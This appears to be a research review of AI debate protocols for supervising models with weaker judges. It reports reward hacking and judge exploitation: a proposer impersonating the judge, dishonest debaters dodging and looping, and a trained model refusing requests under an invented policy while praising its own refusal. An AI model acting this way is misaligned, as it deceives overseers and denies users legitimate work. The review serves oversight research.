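In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model that answered only yes or no. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (coloured-grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in 5 to 60 percent of its attempts. With 20 rebuttals to every critique, each question cost about $500, which is why there were so few.

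Selecting against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell while the proposer's win rate rose. Adding an ordinary critic (m = 1) reduced this overoptimization on LiveCodeBench and Lean, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose. Strengthening the critic to m = 10 made essentially no difference to accuracy in any of the three domains.

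The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because it used more computation. They let the proposer think, without a critic, for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Accuracy improved in every domain, but selection still led to overoptimization in two of them. Debate kept its advantage on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Lean was also the domain where rebuttals lowered accuracy. A likely reason is that one misnamed lemma can make a Lean proof fail, and a judge that cannot run the proof cannot tell whether the lemma exists, so it gives too much weight to the proposer's confident defence.

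Extra reasoning by the judge did not substitute for a critic. When Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before answering on LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose in runs without a critic but hardly changed in runs with one. The researchers concluded that a few paragraphs from a stronger model helped more than extra reasoning by the weak judge.

### Average critiques and worst critiques

The ordinary critic in these experiments was stronger than a single critique would be, because each solution's value was the average of the judge's scores over all 50 critiques. One of the researchers wrote in a follow-up comment that averaging over extra critiques had a large effect, but that searching them for the most damaging one had little effect, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate also included rebuttals.

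A simple model suggests why. Suppose the judge's score for a solution varies normally across critiques, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worst of ten critiques will then lower the score by about 0.15 on average. If this happens equally to correct and wrong solutions, their ranking stays the same, so searching for the worst critique helps only if wrong solutions are more likely to receive a rare critique that lowers their score sharply. If the standard deviation were 0.2 for wrong solutions and still 0.1 for correct ones, the wrong solutions' scores would fall by about 0.31, and the gap between correct and wrong solutions would widen by about 0.15.

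On programming questions, a decisive critique is usually a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program fails. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, where the stronger critiques more often included a correctly computed counterexample. On one question, no sampled critique contained a working counterexample, and optimizing the critic reduced accuracy.

One published example shows what this search rewards. The task is to write a program that gives the expected length of a random walk on a tree with N arms of length M. The walk starts at the centre and stops once it has visited every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from a single sample. In a weak critique, the critic tested two arms of length one, calculated an expected length of 6 and conceded that the formula matched. The judge still gave the solution a 59 percent chance of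 being correct. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's score fell to zero.

The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then four more, on average, to reach the other. The formula is therefore wrong, and the strong critique led the judge to the right verdict, but with a miscalculated number. This judge, which had to answer in a single word, would probably have accepted the same kind of miscalculation as evidence against a correct formula.

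### Why frozen critics may have failed in training

Kenton and colleagues conclude the opposite, that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, because in their preliminary runs training against a frozen critic did no better than training with no opponent. But they report this in one sentence, which also covers runs that allowed draws, and they give no figures or description of the critic's instructions. This is a reason to doubt the best-of-n result, but not enough evidence to reject it.

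Both findings may be right, because best-of-n applies much less optimization pressure than training. It moves a model at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence from its starting point with ten samples, and 2.05 nats with twenty. In the arithmetic runs for which Wang reports KL divergence, the trained models had moved between 5 and 16 nats by the time exploitation was well under way. Distances under the two methods aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Arcadia Alignment gives the same caveat about its own method and says the critic may need to be optimized only once the proposer has begun to exploit an ordinary critic. Some of its accuracy curves with a critic were starting to bend down at the highest levels of selection.

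Training can also find exploits that best-of-n cannot. Best-of-n picks the best of a model's usual answers to each question separately, so a trick that works on one question doesn't carry over to the next. Training reinforces whatever works across thousands of questions. Kenton and colleagues' proposer, for example, learned to impersonate the judge in nearly every solution. A frozen critic that misses such an exploit will miss it for the whole run. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such exploits.

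The critics may also have behaved differently, because Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, while Kenton and colleagues' default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in their main runs, that critic conceded often. If their frozen critics had the same instructions, they may have kept conceding to wrong answers throughout training, which would have made the judge more lenient.

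Arcadia Alignment also averaged each solution's score over 50 critiques, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' main runs the judge saw only one critique before voting. One critique from an untrained model may be too noisy to help much on any single answer, although training averages out some of this noise over many answers.

A critic might also need training only early on. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, the critic no longer improved consistently after about a quarter of training, and accuracy then held. A developer could freeze the critic at that point and test whether the protection lasts. The programming experiments in *RLAC* suggest that it might not, since a frozen critic found fewer real errors with each round. Neither group has published this test.

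### When one critique helps a judge

One critique can improve a judge's verdicts even before any model trains against them, but only with a suitable critic and judge. Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the proposer and found that debate beat consultancy in three of five model pairings. In each pairing, a smaller or older model judged a stronger model's answers.

They measured verdicts with macro-F1, which averages the judge's score on correct answers and its score on wrong answers. Each score combines the share of those answers the judge identified with how often it was right when it gave that verdict. As with the MCC, a judge that always gives the same verdict scores low. For example, a judge that accepts every answer when 60 percent are correct has a macro-F1 of only about 0.38.

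The three successful pairings gained 14 to 16 points on this measure, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut one of these gains to about 7. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, while in the other two pairings they were nearly equal at this. Every strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so the size of this advantage did not predict where debate helped. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

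The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it almost always had. In one unsuccessful pairing, from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the judge worked through the problem in 67 to 82 percent of these transcripts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent, as it summarized the critique instead of testing it.

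A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems and counted debate as successful in five of eight combinations of models and tasks, compared with a consultant who gives extra speeches defending the answer. To test whether debate improves on a static reward model, it is better to compare debate with a judge who reads only the solution, as the macro-F1 scores in the table do.

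| Debater and judge | Task | Judge alone | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
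| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Only the first four rows show a clear gain over the judge alone. The researchers also counted gpt-oss on mathematics as a success, but debate did not beat the judge alone there. It beat consultancy because the consultant's extra speeches had lowered the judge's score to 0.682.

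In the four successful rows, one critique did about as well as a full debate. In the three successful pairings of the original study, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 percent of the time. On programming, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critique did not close the gap with debate. The side-by-side consultants in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment may have done better because they defended different answers, which gave the judge a case against each one.

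The judge may have been adopting the critic's opinion more than testing its arguments. In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. For the larger Qwen pairing, the update reports that the judge's recall, averaged over correct and wrong answers, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop is expected, because a critic tends to be wrong on harder questions. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic despite instructions to check the solution for itself. A commenter objected that a setup with such a cooperative critic is a grader with extra scaffolding and does not test adversarial debate.

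A judge that follows an honest, capable critic gives good labels, but a critic rewarded for every rejection would easily exploit the same judge. Elasky and colleagues measured labels for fixed answers and left the effects of training to later work. Their results therefore don't show that one critique is enough once training starts, or that rebuttals are useless in training, where a rebuttal can counter a critic that has learned to bluff.

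### How much a stronger judge achieves alone

A developer could skip the critic and spend the money on a better judge. Wang tested what this achieves by training two small models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and did not write out any reasoning.

Wang measured a judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. To measure the depth of exploitation, Wang took the wrong answers that the judge would originally have rejected and calculated what share of that margin training had won over. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted at the start and F the share accepted late in training, the depth is

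(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The table gives the results for the smaller model, which answered 33 percent of held-out problems correctly before training. The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 16 percent of the model's wrong answers at the start and 47 percent late in training, a depth of about 0.37.

| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of exploitation | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
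| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |

Better judges tended to be exploited less deeply. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone predicted depth poorly, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had depths from 0.37 to 0.85.

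But even the best judge did not make the models better at mathematics. Held-out accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, did not rise at any check in any of the 12 pairings by more than four percentage points, which is about the size of the measurement error. The judges' errors explain this only for the larger model, because the smaller one did not detectably improve even when its reward was based on the correct answers.

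The accuracy of the training answers rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings checked, Wang traced most of this rise to the models' random samples becoming more like their single most likely answer. The most likely answer did not become correct more often. Researchers who measured only sampled answers could mistake this rise for learning.

A judge can be exploited while accuracy stays flat. Under Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model's accuracy stayed at 33 percent while the judge's acceptance of its held-out answers rose from 47 to 58 percent. The plateau in Kenton and colleagues' debate runs is stronger evidence of protection because accuracy had improved before it leveled off.

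Kenton and colleagues describe exploitation as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Wang tested the broader idea that the gap in ability between judge and model determines how soon exploitation occurs. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the pairing where the judge had the larger advantage was exploited sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the model, but 12 pairings were too few to settle the question. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it could solve about as many of the problems as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they train.

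### Judges that commit to an answer first

How a judge works can matter more than its size. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school problems. The model had to answer without writing out much reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20 percent. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72 to 94 percent but left accuracy unchanged.

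A larger judge, which had 14 billion parameters and played no part in the training, was also fooled, accepting 57 percent of the wrong answers before training and 77 percent after it. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers.

The judge accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. When it was just instructed to recalculate the answer, it still accepted 72 percent, apparently because the proposed answer influenced its calculation. The judge stayed reliable when Zhou used the commit-first procedure to supply the training reward.

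Zhou explains the protection with a simple bound. Suppose the judge works out its answer independently and accepts a solution only if the two answers match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the proposer got wrong. If the judge solves 93 percent of those problems, it will accept at most 7 percent of the wrong answers, however long the proposer trains.

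This is a strong defence when the judge can do the task, but debate is meant for tasks the judge can't do. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments solved about two thirds of the problems. If it did no better on the problems the proposer got wrong, the bound would be at least one third. A matching rule also gives no reward for a correct answer to a problem the judge never solves, so it can't train the proposer to solve problems beyond the judge's ability. A critique can help with those problems, because a judge may be able to check one disputed step of a problem it couldn't solve.

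Committing to a verdict first might also make a judge less likely to copy a critic. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that write their own critique before the verdict with judges that give the verdict first. On health and science tasks, training with the verdict-first judges generally produced better models, especially when the judges were less capable. A weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then rule in line with it, which could explain the result. An outside critic can mislead a judge in the same way, so one bad critique may be worse than none if the judge is weak enough.

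### Judges that reason before grading

After researchers read the answers that reasoning judges rewarded, these judges no longer looked like the most promising way to do without a critic. Liu and colleagues trained judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters on the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that served as their gold standard.

Gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps of training against these judges and then much faster, which suggests that the models had discovered a new strategy. One of the trained models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, learned to refuse requests by citing a policy it had invented. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected used some version of this strategy. The model also wrote a line marking the end of its response, then praised the refusal as if an evaluator were writing.

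The trick also worked on judges not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, the small Llama model scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Another Llama model, trained against a judge that compared two answers, learned to add requirements that its own answer already met to the user's request. GPT-4.1 treated these as the user's own requirements and marked the other answer down for not meeting them.

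Ordinary tests of the judges had not predicted these results. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason but received a grading guide for each request scored 89.7. In training, the second judge was exploited in the usual way, while the first rewarded a trick that also earned high scores from the gold standard. Wang's finding that a judge's initial quality predicts how deeply it will be exploited may therefore hold only for judges of the same kind.

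A critic could expose the invented policy in one sentence, by pointing out that no such rule exists and that the user asked for an essay. Liu and colleagues did not include a critic, so they did not test whether the judge would have accepted that criticism. Explicit warnings did not stop the gold standard from being fooled, so a critic built from a similar model might have accepted the refusal too.

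## Whether questions about subclaims help the judge

In the training runs described so far, the judge had to rule on a whole answer after reading one or two attacks on it. Subclaim queries are meant to make that job smaller. With recursion, the debaters narrow their dispute to a single small claim. With cross-examination, a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent. A judge can also ask an outside source whether a statement is true. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from debates between people or from models that were not being trained.

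### Narrowing the dispute

Barnes and colleagues turned to recursion because free-form debate let dishonest debaters dodge questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Debates like this failed even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters.

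The researchers' new rules worked as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write at the same time, and each supports its position with two to four subclaims in no more than 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to particular subclaims on the other side, or to the way they fit together.
3. The debater under attack either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of its argument, or challenges it.
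4. The debate moves to one of the challenged objections, and a new round begins about that objection alone.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Under these rules, a debater can no longer steer the conversation away from a weak point. If they challenge an objection, the entire debate may depend on it, and if they concede it, the judge can see the weakness. The researchers also told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so a judge who caught a debater in a clear lie could decide the debate on that alone.

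Recursion gave dishonest debaters new strategies, and Barnes and Christiano describe the rules that the team added to counter them. A dishonest debater could make subclaims that were all true but misleading in combination, leaving the honest debater with no false subclaim to attack. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer looked better given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could take the debate to that question and explain why the combination was misleading.

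A dishonest debater could also abuse the rules by looping. If chance decided which debater picked the next subclaim, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached a claim that the judge understood. Under the revised rules, a debater had to give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate went next. If neither debater was willing to do so, the debate ended.

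Debaters could also gain from overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how strongly the outcome favored one forecast over the other, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave that outcome. The dishonest debater then gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or 0.02, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or 5.3, when it is false. On average, it loses about 0.09 per claim.

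These rules don't protect a judge from its mistakes about small claims. Suppose a correct argument breaks down into 100 simple subclaims, and the judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of such subclaims. If its mistakes are independent, it has an 87 percent chance of rejecting at least one of the 100. A critic that knows which subclaim the judge would reject, and can steer the debate to it, will then defeat a correct answer. Although recursion makes each judgment easier, it also lets the debaters choose which judgment the judge makes. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work on how judges' systematic errors let dishonest debaters win recursive debates.

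### Questioning a saved copy

Short subclaims are easy to check but often ambiguous. In the iceberg debates, the ice contained a large air bubble, and "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. Dishonest debaters switched between the two meanings depending on which part of their argument was under attack.

In an invented example, a proposer claims that a backup program is safe to install and offers two subclaims: no user lost data during a trial, and a program is safe if no user lost data in its trial. In fact, three people lost files and quit the trial early. If the critic attacks the first subclaim, the proposer replies that "user" meant someone who finished the trial. If the critic attacks the second, the proposer replies that "user" meant everyone who installed the program, so the trial would have revealed any problem.

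With cross-examination, the critic begins by questioning a copy of the proposer saved right after it made the statement. It asks whether "user" includes people who quit. The copy does not know which subclaim the critic will attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning:

- If it says yes, the first subclaim is false, and the critic can point to the three people who lost files.
- If it says no, the second subclaim fails, because a trial that ignores everyone who quit cannot show that the program is safe.
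- If it sometimes says yes and sometimes no, the critic shows the judge two answers that conflict.

Barnes and colleagues limited questions and answers to 200 characters each and let debaters ask the same question about ten times, then choose which answer to show. The questioning took place outside the main debate, so the judge read only the exchanges a debater quoted. If the copy in the example answered at random, the chance of ten matching answers would be 1 in 512.

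Selective quotation can also hurt an honest debater. If an honest model misreads a question or words its answer badly 5 percent of the time, ten attempts have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one bad answer. A critic rewarded for every rejection would have an incentive to collect these slips and present them as lies. A judge could guard against this by looking at all ten answers, but that would mean more reading.

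Cross-examination also cannot expose a flaw that the debater does not know about. Barnes had this problem while arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

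Questioning a saved copy would not have helped much. The copy could define every term consistently because the argument did not depend on a shifting definition. If asked, it might answer that perpetual motion is impossible, and the judge would then know that the argument had a mistake somewhere. But the critic would still not know which subclaim to attack, just as with an obfuscated argument.

The evidence that cross-examination works in practice is informal. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to reach the right verdict more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They report that cross-examination seemed to help, but support this with worked examples and give no accuracy figures. Their debaters were people, who can't be copied, so they had to imitate the saved copies that cross-examination uses. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to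 the original statement and replayed the debate from there, which required good faith on both sides. A developer can copy an AI debater much more easily by running the model again on the transcript up to the point in question.

### Facts the judge checks for itself

Factual checks appear safer because the answers come from outside the debate, but a judge that can make only a few has to choose them well and interpret the results. In *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, Maiorino reports a series of experiments on this problem. The series grew out of a collaborator's pilot in 2026.

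The pilot ran 318 debates, three on each of 106 questions about three fictional worlds. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read a page-long description of the world and argued for opposite answers. The judge saw only the debate. Before ruling, it could ask an oracle, another copy of the same model that had the description, whether the text supported a particular statement. The oracle was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

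The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 debates) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

A single query raised the larger judge's mistakes from 6 to 28 out of 318. With 20 queries, the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but this is weak evidence that it recovered. If its true error rate were still 5.3 percent, it would make no mistakes in 39 independent debates about 12 percent of the time.

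Maiorino's collaborator read the debates that judges had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One was that the oracle sometimes contradicted a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater when the judge checked it. This accounted for about 60 percent of the larger judge's new mistakes. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it, and the oracle answered "no".

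In other debates, the judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, then took the confirmation as a reason to believe that side. This accounted for about 80 percent of the smaller judge's new mistakes. A confirmed fact should usually change a judge's mind very little. Suppose a dishonest debater's factual statements are true nine times out of ten and an honest debater's are always true. If a judge thinks a debater has a 10 percent chance of being honest, then checks one of that debater's statements at random and finds it true, the judge should raise that chance only to 11 percent.

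### How much of the harm survived

Maiorino then audited the pilot's code and found two serious bugs. The program had recorded every "not addressed" reply as "no", and nearly all the judge's questions had reached the oracle garbled. The miscoded replies would make true statements look false, as in the example of the penalty. Maiorino withdrew the pilot's conclusions about what had caused the mistakes, so the two explanations are now only possibilities.

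Later experiments still found some harm, but less of it.

| Experiment | Queries offered | Rise in judge error, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Pilot debates with the bugs fixed | A few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| The new debates with two judges | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New worlds and stronger models | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

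In the experiment with new debates, Maiorino ran every judgment twice and meant to swap the positions of the two answers the second time, but the program never made the swap. Giving equal weight to the judgments where the correct answer came first and those where it came second raised the estimate to about 4.6 points.

Some of the harm may have come from the process of checking rather than from the facts it revealed. When Maiorino gave judges extra turns that contained no information, their error rose by 1.6 points. Much of the harm disappeared when Maiorino put the questions and answers from real checks in a neutral table for a judge starting afresh. The checks may therefore cause trouble by interrupting judges' reading, or by committing them to the line of questioning they began with. A developer could reduce this problem by having one model choose the checks and another give the verdict.

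The last and largest experiment covered 1,070 questions and seven judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued for the correct answers and Claude Fable 5.1 for the wrong ones. Judges erred on 4.34 percent of questions without queries, 5.11 percent with one query and 4.29 percent with six. With two queries, the error rate was 0.21 points higher than with none, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The results ruled out a rise as large as 1.5 points, the size Maiorino had decided in advance to look for.

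Even the small rise with one query is uncertain. A filter was supposed to block questions that asked the oracle for the answer, but about one in ten of the questions it let through broke that rule or may have broken it. The rise would disappear if such questions had changed the verdict in 0.25 percent of sessions. An early trial also triggered a planned stop because judges were making too few mistakes for an effect to show. Maiorino changed the pairing of debaters and continued the experiment, and disclosed this.

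Strong judges had little room to get worse or better. Without queries, six of the seven judges made mistakes on 0.2 to 2.9 percent of questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made mistakes on 21 percent and so accounted for about 70 percent of all errors. Maiorino concludes that a few checks can hurt a judge, mostly when the judge is weak.

In the same experiment, judges that read the full description of the world without any debate were wrong only 0.59 percent of the time. When they also read the debate, in which one side argued for a wrong answer, they were wrong 2.41 percent of the time, about four times as often. Debate is more useful when the judge lacks the full description, but in that case there may be no oracle that can reliably answer the judge's questions.

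None of the debaters in these experiments trained against a judge that checked facts. A proposer in training would have an incentive to fill its argument with true, easily confirmed statements that are irrelevant to the dispute. If confirmations make the judge favor the proposer, this tactic would exploit the judge, and an accurate oracle would make it more effective.

### Questions to a lone adviser

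A judge can also question the AI advising it. Carro and colleagues compared this arrangement, called consultancy, with debate in experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, and the researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, a single copy defended one answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the judge questioned it between turns.

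People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Those who questioned a consultant went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent, a change easily explained by chance, although they became more confident. Asking questions did not make up for the lack of an opponent. A layperson may not know which question would expose a false claim, but an opponent who knows the subject can point out the problem without being asked.

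The contrast is somewhat weaker than those gains suggest. The group that read debates began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only about nine points higher than the other group's. Judges also could not ask questions during a debate, so the experiment cannot show whether questions would help further when there is already an opponent.

AI judges gained much less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading debates. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the stronger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already.

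Questioning a consultant did not help Claude Sonnet 4 either. Its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent. In a separate test, the researchers instructed some copies to start with true beliefs and others with false ones. After the copies questioned the consultant, accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent in the first group and rose from 11 to 21 percent in the second. We would expect this from a judge that tends to follow the consultant, whichever side the consultant is on.

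The earlier paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) combines the two arrangements in "interactive debate", where two models argue about a story the judge cannot see and the judge may ask clarifying questions after each round. The debaters used best-of-n sampling with 16 samples, which is far less optimization than a training run can apply.

### What happens under training

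The main training runs of 2026 provide almost no evidence about subclaim queries. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. used only critiques and rebuttals, so their judges could not ask questions.

*RLAC* comes closest to training with factual checks, but the result of each outside check set the reward directly. No judge had to choose what to check or decide how much a confirmed fact mattered. The judges in the fictional-world experiments may have gone wrong in making those decisions.

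*When Debate Fails* describes a training run that included recursion. One model, the prover, broke a claim about a long story into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gave each subclaim a probability of being true, and the prover then chose which one to break down further. A stronger model checked the last subclaim. The researchers trained versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, rewarding the prover for exposing bad estimates and the estimator for giving accurate ones.

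The paper's detailed results look more like a failure to learn than the exploitation of the estimator described in its summary. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 percent. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator's probabilities were all near one half even though it had access to the story.

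These models were probably too small for the task, and they had little time to learn it. The prover's weights changed only once every five rounds, so a 100-round run contained about 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds. The researchers argue that the mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn is not just a matter of scale, but they list model size among their limitations. They kept the debates shallow and did not measure whether the prover hid its errors. They describe a version closer to ordinary recursive debate, in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but report no results for it.

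The run does show a practical obstacle to recursion, which can help only if a debater first breaks a claim into subclaims that actually support it. Kenton and colleagues saw a related problem when they required numbered steps, as the proposer's accuracy fell. *When Debate Fails* recommends getting good breakdowns from untrained models first, then training the estimator on them, and only then letting both sides learn together.

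Cross-examination may cause a different kind of instability. A dishonest debater does best if its saved copies all give the same answer, so that they don't contradict one another, and if its opponent can't predict that answer and plan an attack. But an opponent that is a copy of the same model can predict whatever the saved copies would agree on. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates must choose the same move but cannot coordinate privately. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by switching, so training might never settle down.

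Barnes and colleagues also worried about the start of training. Their judges assumed that one debater was completely honest, but early in training both may mislead, so a judge who catches one in a lie learns little about the other. If the judge rewards complete honesty but does not reliably prefer the slightly more honest of two debaters, training cannot gradually lead a model to honest play, even if honest play would win once the model had learned it.

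## Whether the rules of debate can force hidden flaws into the open

A critic gains little from the right to question subclaims if it doesn't know which one is false, and a debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Two newer protocols change the rules so that the critic can win without locating the flaw. Both come with proofs, which assume that the players play well and that the judge's final rulings are correct.

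### Letting the critic be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the proposer (the "prover") breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic (the "estimator") estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into further subclaims. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the last statement.

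Here the proposer has to find a mistake in the critic's probabilities, whereas in ordinary recursion the critic has to find a mistake in the proposer's argument. Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. The critic can say that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true. If the proposer picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Nine of the ten subclaims are true, so on average the proposer gains nothing.

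A proposer that knew where the flaw was could do better by picking a true subclaim. The critic therefore has to know nearly as much as the proposer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues achieve this in their proof by building a critic that consults the proposer's strategy many times.

### How the payoffs work

The proposer gains or loses reward at several points, and the critic's reward is always the exact opposite:

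1. At the start, the proposer gives its answer and the critic says how likely the claim is to be true. The proposer earns a small reward that depends on how much probability the critic gave to the proposer's answer.
2. After each breakdown, the critic's probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim they support. If this differs from the probability the critic gave that claim earlier, the proposer gains the difference if it predicted the direction and loses it if it predicted the opposite.
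3. At the end, the judge's ruling counts as a probability of 0 or 1, and the same rule applies to the critic's last estimate.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds of breakdown, the critic's penalty for an error is 64 times as large at the judge's final check as in the first round. A critic that starts with a false probability must either correct it later, which exposes an inconsistency, or keep defending it until the judge rules. The growing stakes are meant to make the penalty for either choice larger than what the critic gained by lying.

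### Why the argument has to be stable

The rules of debate can force hidden flaws into the open only when the argument has a stable decomposition into subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. A lower ρ means that doubts about the subclaims cast less doubt on the conclusion. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. This is because when exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is wrong, each subclaim has only a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails.

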